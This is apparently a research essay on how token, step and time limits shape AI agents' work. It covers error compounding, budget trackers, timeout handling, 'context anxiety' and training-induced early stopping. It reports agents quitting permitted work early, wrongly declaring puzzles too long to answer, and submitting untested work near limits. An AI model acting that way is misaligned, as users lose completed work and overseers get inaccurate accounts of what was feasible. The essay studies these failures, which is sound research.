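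One model would attempt every task at low and at high effort, in random order and with no stated deadline. In a third set of runs, also at low effort, the harness would run the checks automatically and give the model the results. The researchers would record which checks the model ran on its own and compare errors only on tasks it finished under all three conditions.

If low effort makes agents hasty, they should skip useful checks early in the run as well as at the end, and the automatic checks should restore most of the lost accuracy. If low effort only removes computation, agents should still do the early checks, and the automatic checks should help less because the model would still think too little to act on some of the results. If the skipped thinking was mostly waste, agents should drop checks mainly on the tasks without a trap and make few extra mistakes.

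By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 runs per condition, or 600 in all. Latitude's 155 runs cost $26.79, or about 17 cents each. At that price, 600 runs would cost about $100, although longer and more realistic tasks would cost more.

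## What happens when steps, tool calls or running time run out?

A model that runs out of tokens stops partway through its thinking or its answer. When an agent runs out of steps, it can no longer act or see what its actions did, but everything it has already done stays done. An agent moving customer records to a new database might stop with half of them copied. An agent booking a trip might stop after paying for the flights but before finding a hotel. A limit on running time can have the same effect, and can also stop the agent in the middle of a command.

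### How errors add up over a long run

Even a small error rate matters when a job takes many steps. If e is the chance that an agent makes an error on a step and never repairs it, and the job takes n steps:

chance that every step goes right = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% error rate per step, an agent completes 40 steps without an error 67% of the time. At 2%, this falls to 45%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. For a 50% success rate, the length is about 34 steps at a 2% error rate, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

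The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that an error on one step does not affect the next, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real models break these assumptions because their accuracy per step changes over a long run and they sometimes fix their own mistakes.

Verification makes the biggest difference. Suppose an agent makes errors on 2% of its steps, but testing lets it find and repair four-fifths of those errors. Its rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.4%, and its chance of completing 40 steps without a lasting error rises from 45% to 85%. But checks and repairs also use steps. If they take ten, the job needs 50, and an agent with a limit of 40 must either skip them or leave some of the work undone.

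Whether the risk of failure stays constant during a real task is still in dispute. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. If so, an agent that completes half of the tasks of a given length should complete 80% of tasks about a third as long. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

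Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failing at each step changes during a task. If half of all tasks carry a 0.5% risk per step and half carry 5%, the agent gets through the first 40 steps on 47% of tasks, and through the next 40 on 72% of those. The risk seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task, because most of the high-risk tasks have already failed.

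Repeated runs of the same tasks help separate the two explanations. Using data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Zhao finds evidence against a falling risk for five frontier models in an older set of results. In a newer set, the finding depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even a clearly rising risk would not prove that agents rush near the end, because a context window filling up could also cause it.

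### Agents that know how many calls remain

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling agents their limits improves their performance. Most of the experiments used agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with separate budgets for searches and page visits. After every tool result, a budget tracker showed the agent how much of each budget it had used and how much remained.

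The tracker also came with advice on how to search as the budget ran down. With at least 70% left, the agent was to try three to five varied searches at once and open two or three pages. Between 30% and 70%, it was to narrow its searches. Below 30%, it was to make one focused search and open at most one page, either to check a critical fact or to settle on an answer. Below 10%, it was to avoid the depleted tool and, if it had no calls left and was still uncertain, give no answer.

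The researchers also tried the tracker on customer-service conversations and software bugs, with one budget for all tool calls.

| Task and model | Tool budget | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions (BrowseComp), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of each | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Same | 100 of each | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
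| Same | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Same | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker helped most on the software bugs with a budget of 50 calls, which was too few for many runs. The agent used about 46 calls per task with or without the tracker, so it did better with the tracker on about the same number of calls.

On the web questions, the agent without a tracker made little use of a larger budget. It averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100, usually stopping because it had found a plausible answer or was stuck. With a budget of 10, the informed agent opened more pages than the uninformed one (1.09 per question compared with 0.60). Search agents often open a page to check what a search result suggests, so there is no sign that knowing about a tight limit made the agent check less.

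These results show that information about a limit can improve how an agent works. But the agent also received instructions on how to behave at each stage, so the number alone may not explain the improvement. A fairer test would give both agents the same instructions and show the number to only one of them.

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, called BATS, that decides what to do with a proposed answer based partly on the remaining budget. It checks each condition in the question and marks it as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. If every condition holds, it accepts the answer. If a few remain unverified but the approach looks promising and enough budget is left, it continues. If it finds a contradiction, or has too little budget left to investigate further on the same path, it switches to another approach. A summary of what went wrong replaces the earlier work in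 the context, so the next attempt does not repeat the same mistakes.

With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, about twice as many as the basic agent. But it also used 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. The effect of its verification step is clearer when BATS stops at the first answer it accepts. In that setting, it scored 18.7% with verification and 15.4% without it. On two other sets of questions, removing verification lowered the score by only 1.0 and 1.4 points.

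BATS did well on small budgets too. On a set of Chinese web questions, again stopping at the first accepted answer, its score rose from 29.8% with a budget of three calls to 37.4% with 200. The basic agent never scored above 30.7%, however many calls it had.

### Thinking more or acting more

When running time is limited, more time spent thinking leaves less for acting. Suppose an agent has an hour, generates 80 tokens a second and waits ten seconds for each tool call. It can take about 221 steps if it thinks for 500 tokens before each one, but only 60 if it thinks for 4,000.

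If the extra thinking cuts the agent's unrepaired errors from 2% to 1% per step, it raises the chance of success on a 40-step job from 45% to 67%. But on a 100-step job, the agent that thinks less succeeds 13% of the time, and the one that thinks more always runs out of time.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ran into timeouts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks have strict time limits. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, Trivedy (2026) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53.9% when it used xhigh effort throughout and 63.6% at high effort. Trivedy attributes the lower score to timeouts.

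The final version of LangChain's agent scored 66.5%. It used xhigh effort to plan, high effort to build, and xhigh effort to verify. Trial runs with different divisions of effort gave similar scores, and the final version also reminded the agent to check its work before finishing and warned it about the time. The division of effort may therefore have contributed little, so the score is weak evidence for saving the most thinking for planning and checking.

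The result also depends on how tight the time limits were. Terminal-Bench (2026) later found that eight tasks had resource budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 82% under the original conditions and 92.1% with corrected tasks and four hours for each, about four times the usual limit. Both the tasks and the time changed, so the increase can't be attributed to the longer limit alone. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

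Whether an agent finishes within a time limit also depends on the speed of the computers running the model. If a provider's servers generate tokens half as fast, an agent that does the same work may miss a deadline it would otherwise have met.

Thinking uses no steps, so reducing it doesn't directly help an agent stay within a step limit. Turning thinking off can even make an agent reach the limit sooner, because some agents, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, then take more steps. An operator who turns thinking off to save money may therefore need to raise the step limit.

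Agents can reach similar scores with different numbers of tokens and actions. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4%, but Fable 5 used about twice as many tokens and took fewer actions. These are different models in different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show what either would gain by working like the other.

The meaning of a step also varies. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 requested about two actions per model call, while Claude Opus 4.6 always requested one. Under a limit of 100 calls, GPT-5.4 could therefore take about twice as many actions.

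### What a higher limit buys

*Odysseys* is a set of 200 long web tasks, such as comparing products across several shops or planning a trip and writing it up. Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of them with a limit of 100 steps, and 39% of its runs hit that limit. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, it completed 76.5%, so roughly four-fifths of the runs stopped at 100 steps would have succeeded with more.

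Extra steps helped Opus 4.6 but not the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On 76 of the hardest tasks, the share Opus completed rose from about 10% at 100 steps to 64.5% at 200. Qwen had completed one task by step 100 and no more by step 200. Only about a tenth of its runs reached 200 steps, and it often jumped between browser tabs without making progress.

Many failures near the limit can therefore mean either that the agent needed more steps or that it would have failed anyway. In *CyberGym* (2025), a test of finding software vulnerabilities, nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs failed close to the 100-step limit. The researchers concluded that the limit allowed most solvable problems to finish, but they did not report any runs with a higher limit. The Opus 4.6 results show why that conclusion needs a direct test.

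In other cases, long runs do seem unlikely to succeed. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer questions using a chemistry simulator. The model was right about half the time when it took 5 to 11 steps, but only once in the 11 runs that took 20 or more. All six runs that reached the 24-step limit were wrong. The long runs were mostly failed commands and repeated attempts, so more steps might not have helped. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tested several models on research work, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls improved results, but raising it to 15 added little.

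An agent's last steps can be useful even after it appears to have finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tracked what Qwen3.6-27B did in the SWE-agent coding harness after its patch first passed a test it had run itself. By the end of the runs, the agent had fixed 24 incorrect patches and broken three correct ones. Stopping at the first pass would have saved 59.9% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. Stopping once the same patch had passed four times would have saved about a third of the cost with almost no drop in the success rate.

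### What the harness does at the limit

Some harnesses submit whatever work the agent has done when it reaches a limit. One setting of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro stops the agent after 50 model calls or $2 of spending and submits its edits as they stand. According to *Scrouting* (2026), the agent isn't told about either limit. Other harnesses count the run as a failure. *PAST-Bench* (2026) scores any run that times out as zero, even if the agent had done most of the work.

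Many harnesses warn the agent before its budget runs out. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) adds a running count of commands because agents without one tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *CodeClash* (2025) shows agents their step number and limit after every action, but some models still often use up all 30 turns.

The wording of a warning could make an agent rush. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a second model advises a coding agent. After step 100 of 150, the harness sends the adviser a warning that unsubmitted work will be lost, with an instruction to recommend submitting if the changes address the problem or the agent seems stuck. An agent that follows this advice may submit untested work. *ProgramBench* (2026) uses a safer warning when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain, instructing the agent to wrap up and make sure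 its program compiles.

A harness can also let the agent keep working. *Surfer 2* (2025) clears the agent's memory after 100 steps but leaves the computer as it is, so the agent continues from its half-finished work without a record of its earlier steps.

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, instead pass unfinished tasks to a larger model, which starts again from the original files. In a simulation based on recorded runs, this used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than giving every task to the larger model, with no loss of accuracy. Starting again is safe when the agent is working on a copy of some code, but it would not undo a payment or an email.

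### Haste or interruption?

Agents that fail at a limit mostly seem to have been cut off mid-task rather than to have rushed. When Opus 4.6 scored zero on an *Odysseys* task, it was usually still gathering information and had not started the document it was supposed to produce. In one task, it spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel prices and ran out before writing the trip plan.

The software-bug results from Liu and colleagues allow the same rough estimate as Qwen3-Next's token averages. When the budget rose from 50 calls to 60, Gemini 3 Flash without the tracker went from an average of 46.0 calls to 50.7, and its success rate rose from 36.8% to 53.2%. Runs used an average of only 4.7 of the 10 extra calls, so about 53% of them had finished, averaged over that range. If unfinished runs scored zero, about 85% of the finished runs were right. The same estimate for budgets between 60 and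 70 calls is 82%. As with the token caps, finished work was no worse under the tighter limit.

Failures that look more like haste often happen well before the limit. *Fara-1.5* (2026) found that very short runs by its computer-use agents tended to fail because the agent answered too early, while other failures clustered at the 100-step limit. In LangChain's tests, the most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked fine and stopped without testing it. Trivedy attributes this to a general tendency to accept the first plausible solution, which may have nothing to do with time limits.

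Agents that know the limit, by contrast, seem to pace themselves. With the tracker, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 45.7 calls with a budget of 50 and 55.1 with a budget of 70. If it had worked the same way under both budgets, at most 53% of its runs could have finished within 50 calls, yet it solved 55.4% of the tasks with the smaller budget. The margin is small, but some finished runs must also have been wrong, so the agent probably changed its approach to fit the budget. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these runs finished, so it is unclear whether the agent made more mistakes in the work it completed. Even if it did, it solved far more tasks than the agent that did not know its limit.

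## Do agents react to limits that do not bind them?

An agent may cut its work short because it expects to run out of tokens or steps, even when it has enough to finish. If limits affected agents only by reducing the computation available, this mistaken expectation would not change their behavior. Any shortcuts it causes would therefore be evidence that limits make agents hasty.

An agent can misjudge the room it has, the room its work needs, or both. It has a reason to wrap up early whenever:

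estimated need > estimated room

Suppose an agent has 80,000 tokens left and needs 50,000 to finish its task. If it estimates that it needs 40,000 and has only 30,000 left, it will wrap up early, even though it has also underestimated the work. An estimate here means only the figure a model gives or acts on. Cognition reported this behavior, called context anxiety, in its coding agent Devin, which took shortcuts or wrapped up early because it underestimated how many tokens it had left.

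### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

On September 29, 2025, Marcu (2025) wrote in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that Sonnet 4.5's behavior had made Cognition rethink Devin's design. Kellogg (2025) summarized the reasons the same day in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*: the model saved its thoughts to files and summarized aggressively near the end of its context window. According to fischerafael's retelling of Cognition's findings in *The model that learned to worry*, the model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but too low.

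The error is surprising because Sonnet 4.5 gets a running count of those tokens. The shortcuts also seem unusual for the model, since Cognition praises it in the announcement for testing its own code.

Cognition addressed the problem by turning on a larger context window. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* lists a million-token window as a trial option for Sonnet 4.5. A larger window normally raises both the actual limit and the limit the agent perceives. If the harness still keeps each run under the old limit, only the perceived limit rises, so any improvement must come from the change in the agent's expectations.

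Anthropic saw the same behavior, and compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, did not fix it. Its post about building whole applications with agents describes the remedy, a context reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty window and a written handover. Resets add delay, cost and complexity. Compaction frees much of the window, so its failure is some evidence that the agent was not responding to the actual space it had. But the summary may also have preserved the agent's earlier plan to finish soon, which a well-written handover can leave out.

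The behavior disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" from then on. Better training may be the reason, but Opus 4.5 also does not get the running count that Sonnet 4.5 gets. Anthropic's posts report what its engineers noticed, without figures on how often it happened, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

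The first systematic study of context anxiety used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution has a known length. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 2 disks take 3 moves and 12 disks take 4,095.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) had six models write out every move for 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes. The prompt did not mention a token limit. Other models then read the reasoning and looked for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. If a model gave up for that reason, the researchers counted the failure as driven by anxiety. They attributed other failures to a lack of ability.

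| Model | Share of failures driven by anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model for which the term "context anxiety" was coined, ranks near the bottom. Its trouble in Devin appeared late in long runs, and a single puzzle does not reproduce those conditions.

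After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when a model expressed worry. Correct answers were also 54% longer in those cases. Models overestimated the number of tokens in their answers by about 24% when they had expressed worry and underestimated it by 19% when they had not. The researchers conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up.

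That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers asked the model for each estimate after it had finished, and showed it the answer to count. The estimate may therefore reflect how well the model counts tokens in a finished text rather than what it expected beforehand. A model that gives up also produces a shorter text, and models may overcount short texts.

An error of 24% is also too small to explain most of the giving up. The moves for 10 disks take about 26,000 tokens on a Claude model and 13,000 on the others, while every model could write at least 60,000. Even an estimate 24% too high would fit easily within that limit. A model that gave up must also have misjudged its limit, expected to think at great length, or avoided writing a thousand lines for some other reason.

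The worry was sometimes justified on the largest puzzles. A Claude model needs about 102,000 tokens to answer the twelve-disk puzzle, but both Claude models had a limit of 64,000, so giving up on a puzzle of that size is not an error of judgment.

The 15-point difference could also have other causes. The adjustment treats the model and the number of disks separately, so it doesn't account for cases where eight disks are especially hard for one model, making it both complain more and fail more. Giving up also counts as a wrong answer, so part of the difference comes from the scoring itself.

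The measurements are also rough. In a sample of 50 runs, the judge models flagged worry in 21% of the runs where people saw none, and missed it in 20% of the runs where people saw it. The paper's table of accuracy by puzzle size also includes a score of 98%, which is impossible with one attempt at each of 30 puzzles.

A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, gives better evidence about limits that do not bind, because the longest answers needed only about 7,000 tokens, far below every model's limit. Models that expressed worry were again less accurate, but this time their correct answers were shorter rather than longer. The accuracy comparison does not account for grid difficulty, so harder grids could have caused both the worry and the errors.

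The researchers then tried to remove these expressions of worry by fine-tuning the open model gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions whose reasoning contained none. They trained it only on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Disks | Runs with worry, before | After | Correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
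| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Training more than halved the model's expressed worry at 3 and 5 disks and nearly halved it at 7. But at 7 disks, the model solved only one more puzzle out of 30, so most of the runs that had stopped expressing worry still failed. The worry at 7 disks was therefore mostly a sign that the puzzles were hard rather than the reason the model failed them.

Training only on solutions without worry made a difference. A copy trained on all correct solutions, including worried ones, solved only 46.7% of the 5-disk puzzles. But the two sets of solutions may also differ in other ways, such as how fully they work through each move. The experiment shows that training can change how readily a model gives up, though overestimated token needs may not be the reason.

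### Agents that underestimate the work ahead

On longer tasks, agents usually make the opposite mistake. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without a limit. They then replayed each run turn by turn to the model that had produced it, told the model how many tokens it had used so far, and asked how many more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Asking during a replay kept the questions from affecting the original run.

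The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, searches for information, software bugs and a warehouse simulation with limits on money, time and space. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated their remaining need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually identified the failure only in the last fifth.

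Agents that solved more tasks were not much better at estimating. On the software bugs, Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (71.9%), but its estimated range contained the true figure in only 30.3% of its successful runs. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8% and gave a correct range 44.3% of the time.

Even these poor estimates were useful. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Stopping those runs was the same kind of mistake as context anxiety, in which an agent ends its work too early.

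The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. The Tower of Hanoi models also underestimated the tokens they used, except when they expressed worry, and the agents in *BAGEN* had little reason to worry because they worked without a limit. The length of the puzzle is also easier to predict. Anyone who knows the formula can see that 12 disks need thousands of moves, while a software bug may look simple until the first fix fails. This difference would probably lead to high estimates for the puzzle and low ones for the bug, although neither study tested the same models on both.

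Cognition's report was about the space left in the context window, while Lin and colleagues asked about the work left to do. An agent can underestimate both and still wrap up too early, as in the example at the start of this section.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares the optimism of AI models with the planning fallacy, the human tendency to expect projects to take less time and money than they do.

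Training can improve some of these judgments. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to predict whether a task was feasible, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the number of tokens was harder. Even after further training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true number at most 47% of the time. *BudgetThinker* (2025) instead inserts markers into a model's thinking to show how much of the budget it has used, and trains the model to follow them. The model then doesn't have to estimate how much budget is left, but it must still judge how much work remains.

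### Compacting early

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2026) used the term "context anxiety" for a different behavior, clearing the context window long before it is full. They let agents decide when to compact their history. The agents answered questions about US government finances from a large set of documents, or competed in machine-learning contests. A live display showed them how full the window was, and the researchers told them to consider compacting only when it was 85% full.

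The researchers then removed that instruction. The table shows how full the window was when an agent first compacted, taking the median over tasks.

| Model | Context budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128K tokens | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256K tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128K tokens | almost never compacted | 16% |

GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. Misjudging the remaining space is unlikely to explain the other models' changes, because a live display showed how much was left. They may have a habit of keeping the context short, which can be sensible because accuracy tends to fall as the text grows.

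Early compaction was not always harmful. With budgets of 128K tokens or more and no timing instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower when they compacted their own context than when the harness did it for them. Opus, which compacted earliest, showed no comparable loss. The content of an agent's summary may therefore matter more than its timing.

Opus 5.5's response to warnings is closer to what Cognition described. With a budget of 64K tokens, the harness warned each agent when the window was nearly full. The other models mostly compacted their context and carried on, but Opus usually gave its final answer, even though it could have freed space and continued. It also scored lower than it did with automatic compaction, except at large budgets. At least in this harness, a 2026 Claude model still tends to wrap up near a limit.

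### Urgent wording and stated budgets

A user can also convey urgency without setting a limit. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions with and without an added sentence saying, for example, that the user was in a big hurry. All six models are now old.

| Questions | Average change in length with urgent wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
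| Common sense | −10.6% | Almost unchanged |
| School mathematics | −8.4% | Almost unchanged |
| Graduate-level science | −5.5% | Higher for most models |

These models did not make more errors, though a hurried person usually would. They may have treated the sentence as a request for a short answer. Shorter thinking probably did not cause the gains on the science questions. A DeepSeek version of Llama had one of the largest gains, from 33.8% to 38.0%, but its answers became only 0.8% shorter.

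Wang and colleagues also had models find a bomb on a grid before it exploded. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used up 5 seconds of the countdown. Two of the four models tested, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less at each step as time ran out. They did not do this without a countdown, so the countdown probably caused the change. But the limit was real here, and a shorter answer left more time to move.

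Telling a model that it has a certain token limit can change its accuracy even when the real limit is different. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, kept the real cap at 2,048 tokens, which was enough for the task, and told Qwen3-8B that it had 128, 256 or 2,048. The only clear effect was an improvement on mathematics problems in Thai, where the model got 63.2% right when told 128 and 58.1% when told 2,048. In German, the smaller number lowered accuracy by 2.85 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

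A limit far above what a model uses may also affect how long it thinks. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a Claude model used an average of 437 thinking tokens when the limit was 1,024, 575 when it was 4,096, and 620 when it was 8,192. The lowest limit may have cut off some of the longest runs. That can't explain the increase from 575 to 620, because the model never came close to either of the larger limits, but that increase is small.

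### Limits left over from training

A model may also act as if it were under a limit that existed only during training. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small open models on mathematics problems, capping the length of each attempt. An attempt that reached the cap without an answer scored zero. The researchers then tested the models with much larger caps.

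The table shows the percentage of competition problems that each version of Qwen3.5-4B got right. The first three trained versions had a cap of 8K tokens in training. The last two learned by imitating correct solutions of at most about 4K tokens.

| Training | Tested at 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Zero for unfinished attempts | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
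| Extra penalty for nearing the cap | 44.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Forced answer at the cap | 7.0 | 31.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Imitating solutions cut short | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |
| Imitating naturally short solutions | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |

The standard training made the model far better under the old cap, but the trained model gained nothing from raising the limit beyond 16K. When both were allowed 64K tokens, a version trained with a 4K cap used about 5,000 on average, compared with about 27,000 for the original model. The capped model was therefore not short of computation when tested.

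When the researchers removed the 4K model's final answer and made it continue, up to four times, it used about 2,600 more tokens but got no more of the competition problems right at 64K. Training under the cap seems to have changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops. Similarly, a student choosing gambles might learn a crude method under the 15-second limit and keep using it after the limit is removed.

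The solutions in the last two rows of the table were all short, but only the ones that the researchers had cut off made the model worse with a large budget. The harm therefore comes from training that rewards answering before the reasoning is complete, not from short examples alone.

This gives a plausible explanation for some context anxiety. Devoto and colleagues report that Kimi K3's training penalized overly long runs, and suggest that this may have taught it to save tokens even when it had plenty left. But the explanation remains untested for large agents, because Zavidnyi and colleagues tested only models with about four to five billion active parameters, and Devoto and colleagues had no version of Kimi trained without the penalty.

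The capped models may have learned only to favor reasoning that used to fit, with no internal record of an 8K limit and so no false belief about their budget. In that case, telling them about the larger budget would not help. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained on stated budgets largely ignored them, much as Qwen3-14B did when Carlon and colleagues told it to stay within a token limit.

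### Separating the stated limit from the real one

Nabi and colleagues directly tested whether an agent's expectations matter by varying the stated limit and the real one independently. Their coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, had to repair 136 short programs, four times each under every condition. At each turn, it submitted a whole program and received only the number of hidden tests the program passed.

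Some runs had an enforced cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some prompts stated this cap, whether or not it was enforced. Others had a placebo sentence of similar length that gave no information about limits.

| Sentence in the prompt | Solved without the cap | Solved with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| States the limit | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Unrelated to limits | not tested | 60.7% |

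The results in the "None" row and the runs with a false limit give two separate effects:

effect of the real limit = 53.5 − 73.5 = −20.0 points

effect of the stated limit alone = 76.5 − 73.5 = about +3 points

The agent showed no sign of harmful rushing when it had a false limit, and seems to have mostly ignored it. In 121 of those 544 runs, it kept going until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, more than 25 times its stated limit.

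The small gain may not come from the stated limit. Under the real cap, adding the unrelated sentence as a placebo raised success by 7.2 points over adding no sentence, so any added sentence may help. The runs without the cap had no placebo to test this. Compared with the placebo, stating the limit lowered success by 2.8 points under the real cap (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7) and by 4.2 points under a tighter cap (−8.1 to −0.2). Stating a real limit may therefore slightly reduce success on these tasks, although a budget tracker with advice on pacing helped search agents.

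The experiment favors the computation view for this model, but the agent had little opportunity to be hasty because it could not read other files, run its own tests or choose how many checks to make. The model also had not been trained to follow a token budget, unlike the Claude models that receive a countdown.

A test on current agents would need longer tasks, such as software bugs that a model usually fixes in about 100,000 tokens. The real limit could be 60,000 tokens or a million. The prompt would state a limit of 120,000 or a million, or contain an unrelated sentence, and researchers would run every combination on the same tasks. An agent told it had 120,000 tokens would normally finish before finding out whether that limit was real. Researchers could ask for its estimates on replays, as Lin and colleagues did, so the questions would not change its work.

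In this test, every agent can use a million tokens, but some are told their limit is 120,000. If limits only take away computation, the stated number should make no difference. If limits make agents hasty, those told 120,000 should read fewer files, run fewer tests and make more mistakes than those told a million. If the thinking they skip is mostly waste, they should think less and solve just as many tasks. Running the same test on two copies of an open model, one trained with a length penalty and one without, would show whether such penalties cause agents to react to the stated limit.

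## Do people and models spend extra effort in the same places?

When nobody is hurrying them, models think longer about the problems that take people longer on most of the tasks researchers have tried, though the match is often loose. Models and people differ more in when they give up. On some tasks, people's longest attempts tend to succeed, while models' tend to fail.

### Problems that take people and models longer

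The best-known evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025). They compared people's response times with the number of thinking tokens DeepSeek-R1 used on seven types of problem: arithmetic in numerals and in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgments about short stories, and visual puzzles made of colored grids. The number of participants varied widely by problem type. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, list 24 people for the 32 syllogisms and 310 for the relational problems.

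Within a type of problem, the time people took and the number of tokens models used had an average correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about a third of the variation. Across the seven types, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven averages. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both people and models the least effort and the visual puzzles took the most. Two extremes like these can produce much of a correlation that high.

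A model might also have learned which problems look hard, and write more about those even when it doesn't need to. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore used 160 very short stories whose form gives no clue to their difficulty. The 120 participants saw the beginning and end of a story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. After adjusting for text length, Arthur found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between human and model effort for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step, and the gap between it and R1 was within the margin of error. Training in reasoning may therefore explain only part of the match.

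On other tasks, models' reasoning length is less closely linked to how long people take. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), the highest correlation between any model's reasoning length and people's response times was 0.25. Reasoning length correlated more strongly with human disagreement, at up to 0.50. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports a similar link with disagreement over 50 invented words, but only o4-mini showed it reliably under both versions of the prompt. A long chain of thought may sometimes mean that a question is debatable, even if people answer it quickly.

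People and models can also struggle with the same problem for different reasons. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested both on code deliberately made hard to read. Small reasoning models tended to fail where people failed, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. But having to hold more information in memory affected people and made little difference to the models, which instead had trouble following the program's logic.

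### Choosing between two offensive posts

Most of these researchers measured the difficulty of existing problems, but Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, controlled difficulty as part of the experiment. In the study, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged the same pairs.

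Choosing between two posts is easy if only one contains a racist slur. If both contain the same slur, the judge has to consider something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer on pairs with the same slur than on other pairs, and the models used between 51% and 306% more thinking tokens.

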